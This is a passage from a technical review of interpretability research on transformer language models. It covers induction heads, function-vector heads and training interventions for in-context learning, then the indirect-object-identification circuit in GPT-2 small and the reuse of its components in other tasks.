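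The second argument comes from an altered architecture in which induction is easier to learn. Normally, a head's key at a position describes only that position's stream. In the altered models, each head can mix in the key from the position before:

new key(s) = σ(α) · key(s) + (1 − σ(α)) · key(s−1)

The model learns α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "ley" is nearly the key of "urs", so a head can find "ley" without help from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed the later-token gain, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This intervention shows only that induction is enough to produce the gain. Larger models could also use other mechanisms.

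Ablation gives the most direct evidence. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and left later heads' attention patterns unchanged. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, they consider the evidence only suggestive, because the gain could also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. They didn't ablate heads in the large models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

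The evidence for large models comes partly from examples, such as the translation head and the pattern-matching head. The pattern-matching head was tested on lines of text that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, with a number labelling the template. At the label of "January bird", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which follows the same template, and much less to that of "grey bird", which shares a word but not the pattern. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. The head also does literal induction on random tokens.

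The remaining arguments are weaker. Since the two-layer mechanism compares vectors, it could match meanings if earlier layers supplied vectors for meanings. And the measurements look alike in small and large models, which suggests that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues rate how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
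|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and gain appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads removes the gain | Strong | Medium | No test |
| Some heads do abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism would produce a gain | Weak | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | Analogy only |

The causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is strong only in models without MLPs, which nobody uses in practice. This evidence concerns the improvement in a model's predictions for tokens later in the context and, apart from a few examples, does not measure few-shot learning.

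### Function-vector heads

In ablation studies by Crosbie and Shutova and by Bansal and colleagues, removing induction heads from pretrained models substantially reduced few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt, who cite these studies, suspected that some of the removed heads had another role.

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently discovered function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". It comes from the outputs of particular attention heads, and adding it to a model's residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

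Yin and Steinhardt find the heads in three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average each head's output. The average should keep what the prompts have in common, the task, while the particular countries and capitals largely cancel out.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo.
3. Run a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and record how much the model's output for the right answer rises.

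A head's function-vector score is this rise averaged over tasks. To check the scores, the researchers summed the average outputs of the 2% of heads that scored highest and, on corrupted prompts, added the sum to the residual stream a third of the way through the model. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models they tested, though not in Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

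They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

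To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of each model's heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, using ten-example prompts. Removing function-vector heads still cut accuracy sharply. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

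In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads reduced the later-token gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type reduced the gain little more than removing random heads did. This fits poorly with the strong ablation results of Olsson and colleagues, but those came from models without MLPs, and all of Yin and Steinhardt's models have them.

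These results count against the strong hypothesis for few-shot learning, at least if induction heads are defined as heads that score highly on random tokens. Heads that do only fuzzy induction could score low on that test, so the ablations might not have removed them. The ablations also test only the finished model, so they don't show whether induction heads were necessary earlier, while the model was learning to use examples.

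### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked directly for heads that copy meanings. They propose that language models have token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They took the idea from a theory of human reading in which people recognise familiar words as wholes and sound out unfamiliar ones letter by letter.

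Words that span several tokens help distinguish heads that copy only the next token from heads that carry the whole word. If a tokeniser splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", the first kind of head will promote "card", while the second should also contain information about "inals". Feucht and colleagues patched each head's output into a new context and checked whether it raised the probability of the token after next as well as the next one. They found such heads in four open models.

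They then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7b and tested it on lists. One prompt gave ten French words and the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Other prompts tested synonyms, antonyms, and exact copying of English words or nonsense strings. As they removed more token induction heads, nonsense copying failed much sooner than the tasks that depend on meaning. When they removed concept induction heads, translation, synonyms and antonyms failed while nonsense copying survived. Removing either kind had little effect on copying ordinary English words, since a model can copy "windowpane" by its tokens or by its meaning.

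When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, the model also began to paraphrase text that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When they did the same to Llama-3-8b, it rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the meaning in the outputs of concept induction heads is tied to a particular language. They took these outputs from a prompt that translates "niño" (child) from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so these heads determined the meaning of the answer, and other parts of the model determined its language.

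These results support the idea of fuzzy induction, since models do contain heads that find a matching item and copy its meaning. But Olsson and colleagues expected the heads that copy random tokens to do this too, and in Llama-2-7b a largely separate group does it. The low copying score of their translation head is consistent with this, because a head that writes a meaning need not raise the logit of the exact token it attends to.

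### Whether an induction head has one job

If each part of a crisp circuit has one describable job, it matters whether induction heads do anything besides induction. The test on random tokens shows only what a head does when no other cue is available, so it can't answer this question.

Olsson and colleagues found individual heads that copy random tokens and also translate or match patterns, and they offer two explanations. A head may carry out a single general procedure, "find something similar and continue in the same way", that includes literal copying as a special case. For instance, translating from English to English is the same as copying. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads the original token vectors and match abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added to them.

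Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models and found that some induction heads later became function-vector heads. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

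Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some heads' induction scores fall as they become function-vector heads. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn function vectors and is then replaced by them. Or these heads may end up doing both, with their induction scores falling because their attention now serves more than one purpose. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still damages few-shot learning. That result shows that function-vector heads can work without doing induction, but it is weak evidence about the heads that score highly on both measures, which may well do both. The first conjecture also does not explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

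### Training a model with less reason to copy

If few-shot learning develops from induction heads, it should appear late or work poorly in a model that never forms them properly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what the training loss rewards.

The Hapax method ignores the loss at every token that a model could predict by induction. In practice, this means any token that completes a sequence of two or more tokens already present in the context. In "Mr Dursley met Mrs Dursley", the second "D" still counts toward the loss because "Mrs D" has not occurred before, while the second "urs" and "ley" do not. Those two tokens remain in the model's input, but predicting them correctly does not lower the loss.

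Sahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. A stricter version also ignored tokens that closely resemble a copyable one, such as "National" with and without a space before it, for a total of 52.5%.

The change weakened copying. On repeated random tokens, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model, and the stricter version was 89% less accurate. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, and most of the rise was sudden. Only one head reached that score in the Hapax model, where prefix matching developed gradually. Of the Hapax model's ten best prefix-matching heads, six lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Those six would have been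 classified as induction heads based on their attention scores alone.

The Hapax model was still capable of abstractive learning, which Sahin and colleagues tested on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating single words. It was more accurate on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance, which can help a model that copies. When the researchers removed such examples, the Hapax model was more accurate in 26 of 28 significant comparisons. Both models acquired abstractive learning at about the same point in training. As expected, the Hapax model did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks where the difference was significant.

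The stricter version did less well, beating the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 tasks in the standard test and on 16 of 26 when the answers did not appear among the examples. Sahin and colleagues attribute this to its heavier masking, which also removes useful training signal.

They also re-examined the later-token gain, which jumped early in training in the ordinary model, as usual, but got worse over time in the Hapax models. When they measured it only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could come from copying, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and its gain did not differ significantly from that of the Hapax model. The phase change in the later-token gain therefore seems to reflect the model learning to copy, and most of what Olsson and colleagues measured was probably literal induction.

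This experiment is the strongest evidence against the developmental version of the hypothesis, because it intervenes on training rather than only observing it. However, Hapax left some copying in place, and the small amount of induction that remained might be enough for few-shot learning. Training also stopped at step 19,900. Sahin and colleagues used the same training settings as the Pythia models, where function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, so the experiment covers the start of these heads' development but not the long period in which they strengthen. Function-vector heads did form in the Hapax model, though, and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

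### Which training data produces the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, approached formation from the data, asking which training texts strengthen a given head. Retraining a model once for every text would be far too expensive, so they estimate each text's effect with an influence function:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on text z, f measures how well the head does its job, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) approximates how the weights would move if z counted slightly more in training, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in f.

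Researchers computed the influence of every text in the period when induction heads form, for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code, database records and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". In the smallest model, the top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models to check the estimates. Ignoring high-influence texts, up to 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random texts had little effect. Texts that mattered for one induction head also mattered for the others, but much less for other kinds of head.

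No small set of texts was essential, though. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential texts, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in a stretch of training. Influential texts were spread evenly over the period, so the sudden appearance of the heads doesn't come from a sudden change in the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence for induction builds up steadily until the heads form, and that repetitive texts make them form sooner.

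They also generated artificial texts with the same repetitive patterns. Adding these texts raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied. The 160-million-parameter model improved more with patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model (9.8%) than with patterns taken from itself (2.6%).

When Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened induction heads by changing the training data, in-context learning changed in the same direction. They present this as direct causal evidence for the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens, and Sahin and colleagues also found that this kind of measure falls when copying weakens. The result therefore conflicts with the Hapax experiment only if later-token loss is treated as a measure of few-shot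 learning. Repetitive text might also improve later predictions without involving the induction heads, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

### Models that reuse layers

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models based on the same 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second, a grown model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers near its centre, with each copy then training independently. The third, a looped model, ran a block of eight layers twice in every pass, so it had only 28 distinct layers.

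Growing a model by duplicating its layers also copies its induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced back the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the final grown model. All twelve came from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them came from two heads that already did induction before the model first grew.

The researchers then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the later-token gain more. When they removed larger shares of induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. So induction heads can contribute more to few-shot learning than they do in ordinary transformers, although function-vector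 heads still contributed more in every model tested.

Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text after they removed 9% of the heads. The increase soon levelled off when they removed function-vector heads, but kept growing with position when they removed induction heads. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads still raised the loss more, even late in the text. The later-token gain doesn't show this, because it subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, which cancels any increase that is the same at both. A large effect on the gain therefore doesn't mean that induction heads matter most for predicting late tokens.

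### Giving the model another way to copy

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave transformers a separate component for copying. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a common training dataset, have already appeared within the preceding context of about 4,000 tokens. An ordinary model has to pass every copied token through the same output layer that scores the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi's component points to an earlier position instead and predicts whatever token is there. The final prediction is a mixture,

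P(token) = (1 − λ) · P(ordinary output) + λ · P(copy)

where the model chooses λ afresh at each position.

They then counted induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a repeated random sequence and a cutoff of 0.3 for the average attention to the correct token. On sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, and the copy-paste models had 4. These counts aren't comparable with those of Sahin and colleagues, who used a much higher cutoff of 0.8. The copy-paste models usually concentrated copying in a single head with sharply focused attention. Training produced fewer induction heads when models had another way to copy, which suggests that ordinary models spread this simple procedure over many heads partly because no single head does it well enough.

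The ordinary version fell far short of exact induction on longer sequences. On sequences of 2,048 tokens whose second half repeated the first, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would have got by guessing uniformly from its vocabulary. These sequences fit within the model's training context length, and perfect induction would have predicted nearly every token in the repeated half. The copy-paste version with full attention predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested.

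## The name-mover circuit for picking the indirect object (2022)

An induction head accounts for one step of a prediction, but Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behaviour in a pretrained model with MLPs, from the tokens of the prompt to the final logits. They studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary, who receives the drink, is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

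### The task and the baseline

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, which they filled in from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Each template has two versions, one for each order of the first two names. Every name is a single token, so the names always fall at the same positions within a given template.

Besides the logit difference, they measured the probability of the right name, which compares that name with the whole vocabulary. On the 100,000 prompts that gave the average logit difference of 3.56, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 49%. A model can rank Mary far above John and still give much of the probability to other words. After "gave a bone to", for example, the next word could be "the", as in "the dog".

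In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million prompts that fit one of the two name orders and found failures for some names, including Lisa, that the averages don't show. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it looked easy to explain. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, they call this "streetlight interpretability", the study of behaviours that researchers can already see clearly. They warn that the task is probably not typical of what language models do.

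### A three-step procedure

The proposed procedure is short:

1. Find all the names in the text so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The procedure has no step that refers to subjects or objects, and it gives the indirect object only because, in these templates, the giver's name is repeated and the recipient's name appears once.

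Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement the procedure, each at a particular position in the prompt. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, using altered prompts with three unrelated names. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### Name movers

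Wang and colleagues started at the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and measured the change in the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 reduced it sharply, so these heads normally increase the logit difference in Mary's favour. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the correct name.

The researchers suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. One piece of evidence is that the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 prompts.

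In a second test, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass this check. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

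The tests support the label "name mover", but they don't explain why the heads attend to one name rather than the other. A name mover that attended to John would promote John in the same way.

### S-inhibition heads

Information in the model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the keys that the name movers read at "Mary" and the first "John" can't contain information about John's second appearance. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers through the query at the final "to".

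Path patching identified four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which act at the final "to" and put about half of their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, because these heads normally reduce attention to the subject.

The heads could do this by passing on the repeated name ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the second name"). To find out which, Wang and colleagues ran the model on six kinds of prompt that vary the two signals separately. They inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each into a run on the original prompt. In the running example, the results look like this:

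| Names in the prompt that supplied the outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | Avoid John | Avoid the second name | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | Avoid an unrelated name | Avoid the second name | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Avoid Mary | Avoid the second name | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | Avoid John | Avoid the first name | −0.99 |
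| Bob, Alice … Bob | Avoid an unrelated name | Avoid the first name | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | Avoid Mary | Avoid the first name | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. In the fourth row the name signal still counts against John, but the position signal counts against Mary and the model switches to John. Wang and colleagues fit the results with a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

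where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The position signal may tell later heads how far back the subject's first mention is. It doesn't seem to be a fixed place in the text, because the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56) when the researchers took the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the subject's two mentions. Wang and colleagues say in the companion post that their evidence for the distance explanation is slight.

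Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, isolated the signal more precisely. They split each head's weight matrices into 64 components, each of which writes along a single line in the residual stream. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components account for most of the connection to name mover 9.9. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with points along one such line, moving in one direction made 9.9 attend less to the first name, and moving in the other made it attend less to the second. The effect didn't depend on which names were in the prompt, so this component carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

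Swapping these signals between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. The position signal seems to be the main influence on the choice without fully determining it, which fits the table above.

The S-inhibition heads also appear to be where the final position receives the answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads at the final "to" for which swapping their outputs between prompts also swaps the answers. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough, but no single head or pair was.

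### Two routes for detecting repetition

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their outputs depend on where the first one was, so an earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, the vectors that these heads copy from, and found four earlier heads with a clear effect, which form two pairs.

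Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. On random tokens, they attend strongly to an earlier occurrence of the current token whenever there is one, so they aren't specific to names. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. They suspect that the heads copy the position of the earlier occurrence, but didn't check the OV matrices for this.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". This is the attention pattern of an induction head, and both heads pass the usual tests on repeated random tokens. They rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that the previous token was "John".

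On its own, an induction head would promote "went" as the next word, but this circuit uses the position information in its output. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads to alter the position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The researchers did not work out how an induction head's output comes to carry a position.

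This result doesn't show where the weaker name signal comes from. The simplest possibility is that the S-inhibition heads read the name from the second "John", since they already attend to it.

Three more heads influence where the S-inhibition heads attend by affecting their keys. Head 0.10 is a less precise duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 are less precise induction heads. Wang and colleagues think these three heads amplify the position signal.

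### The whole circuit on one prompt

In the order in which the model runs them, the main heads do the following on the running example:

| Heads | Position at which they act | Token they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John" |
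| Induction: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | "went" | The same position, by way of the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A query that lowers attention to "John" |
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |

If the prompt began "When John and Mary", the induction heads would attend to "and" instead of "went", the position signal would point to the first name, and the name movers would attend to the second. The model only needs to rule out "John", so it never needs to represent "Mary" as the answer before the name movers attend to it.

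### Negative and backup name movers

Path patching to the logits also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that reduce the logit of the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

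The researchers found another group of heads when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other late heads had begun to write the correct name, and the negative heads had become less negative. The effect of head 10.7 even reversed, so that it promoted the correct name.

Wang and colleagues selected eight of the heads that now had the most direct influence, excluding any that belonged to another group, and called them backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. They used an arbitrary cutoff, an effect of at least 2%. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like weak name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second.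 The researchers suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

These groups have since become a standard test case. *ObserverBench* (2026), for example, uses the same lists of name movers, backups and negative heads to test methods that predict the effect of removing heads.

### How well the circuit passed its own tests

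With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the 26 heads gave a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance using 1.1% of its head-position pairs.

Faithfulness turned out to be an easy test to pass. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less precise heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would have preferred this smaller circuit and missed the backup heads.

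Completeness tests separated the two circuits more clearly when the researchers removed random subsets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the model. The full circuit's score stayed close to the model's, while the 13-head circuit's fell well below it. But using the greedy search for difficult subsets, they found some on which both circuits failed. In the worst case for the full circuit, its score and the model's differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the circuit's entire logit difference. One subset they found combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures don't suggest any obvious missing piece, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit leaves out.

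Every head passed the minimality test, though some only narrowly. The smallest effects, from backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, were about 1% of the original logit difference. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 improved the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passed because the test counts changes in either direction.

The minimality results also show how much the circuit depends on each class of head:

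| Class removed from the circuit | Number of heads | Circuit's remaining logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 1.31 |
| Name movers | 3 | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 4.07 |

The circuit depends most on the S-inhibition heads, which have no listed backups. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the same kind of information by different routes, but neither class can replace the other. Removing either one eliminates most of the logit difference, so their signals seem to add together. The negative heads, however, seem to compensate for each other. The circuit scores between 3.1 and 3.3 with one of them removed, and reaches 4.07 only when both are removed.

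An ablation can easily hide a class of heads. The researchers at first made the mistake of averaging activations over prompts in which one name always repeats, so removing the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. They later switched to prompts with three unrelated names.

### What the circuit leaves out

The 26 heads are not enough to perform the task on their own. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the twelve MLPs, which operated normally in every test of the circuit, so the 87% is the score of the heads and MLPs together.

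Removing the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers John. Removing any one of the later MLPs does little damage, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1. So the later MLPs are essential as a group, either because they share the work or because the others compensate when one is removed. The first MLP may put each token's vector into the form that later heads read. That would fit the copy-score test, which starts from the residual stream just after this MLP.

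The circuit's connections are also less certain than its list of heads. One of the researchers later applied causal scrubbing, the method Redwood Research had used on induction heads, and reported the results in the comments on the companion post. With all the MLPs left free, the model kept 50% of its logit difference on average. In a stricter version, which allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, it kept 22%. Both figures are well below the 87% for faithfulness, which tests whether the right heads are in the circuit but not whether they influence each other only in the ways the diagram shows.

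Averaging over templates may also hide several slightly different circuits. The standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40%, and Wang and colleagues have no good explanation for it. In the companion post, they say that each template probably uses its own variant of the circuit, and that they may have found the variant most active across all templates. The meaning of the sentence could matter too, since a kiss is more likely than a bone to be given to a person.

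The circuit led to one successful prediction. Adding a sentence about Mary, so that both names appear more than once, made the model prefer the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts. The researchers concede that they could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

### Reuse in a task about colours

A circuit is more interesting if other tasks use its components too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the name-mover circuit's components in a different task. Each prompt describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour.

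GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. They first confirmed that it solves the name task with the same classes of heads as GPT-2 small. One difference was that its main negative head, 19.1, helps by attending to the second mention of the subject and lowering that name's logit, whereas its counterpart in the small model works against the correct answer.

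On the colour task, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question has occurred before. Content-gatherer heads then carry information about the pencil to the final position, and mover heads attend to "blue" and copy it. Repetition thus helps the mover heads find the word to copy, whereas in the name task it marks the name not to copy.

Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherers by blocking these heads' attention to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as random guessing among the three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

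The researchers compared the two circuits by taking the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover matter only in the name task, and three content gatherers matter only in the colour task. The 78% figure depends on the 2% cutoff, and the researchers say there is no agreed way to measure overlap.

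Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. A circuit for choosing a later year shared 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit. A circuit for recalling capital cities shared 4 of its 16, and all four were mover heads.

### Repairing the colour circuit

GPT-2 medium always answered the colour questions with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads from the name task were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. A repeated name guides these heads in the name task, but no colour needs to repeat within the question, so they lacked that cue.

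Merullo and colleagues supplied the missing cue by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention at the final position equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. The effect of the inhibition heads on the mover heads is more informative. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right one stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, just as expected from the name circuit.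 This shows that GPT-2 medium has a working connection from inhibition heads to movers that doesn't depend on names, though the model normally doesn't use it well for colours.

### A general routine or a circuit for one task

Several results suggest that the heads do more than their names imply. Most of GPT-2 small's name movers and backups also promote the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't copy only names. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that, on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. At a comma, for instance, they attend to items already on the list.

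The same study tested this use of the heads with shopping-list prompts. Each prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. By adjusting three components of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, the researchers could direct name mover 9.9 to different objects according to their place in the list. When they chose the best setting for each position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As in the colour experiment, the researchers supplied information about the answer, so the result shows that the model has a mechanism for selecting an item by position and could use that mechanism better.

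The signal begins to break down at around nine or ten objects, because the settings for neighbouring positions crowd together. The name task requires the mechanism to separate only two candidates, so this higher limit is evidence against the circuit being built only for indirect objects.

The evidence for a fixed set of general-purpose heads is weaker in larger models. In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues found that the name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. At least five of XL's top ten heads for the name task still act as positive or negative movers in the colour task, but other heads matter more there. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same procedure through different heads.

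In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) found the same contrast in retrieval tasks, where the model must look up something stated in its prompt. They ran a model on a prompt asking for the city in a story, then copied the residual stream at the last token, partway through the model, into a run on another story with a different question. The model then named the second story's city. Such experiments worked in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models consistently used their middle layers to determine what to retrieve and later layers to retrieve it.

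The retrieval heads were much less consistent. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that copied the city only when it had a particular name. Head 22.9, for example, contributed when the city was Cusco but had little direct effect for other cities. Their case study covers a narrow set of questions, but it shows that no single group of mover heads handles every retrieval in that model.

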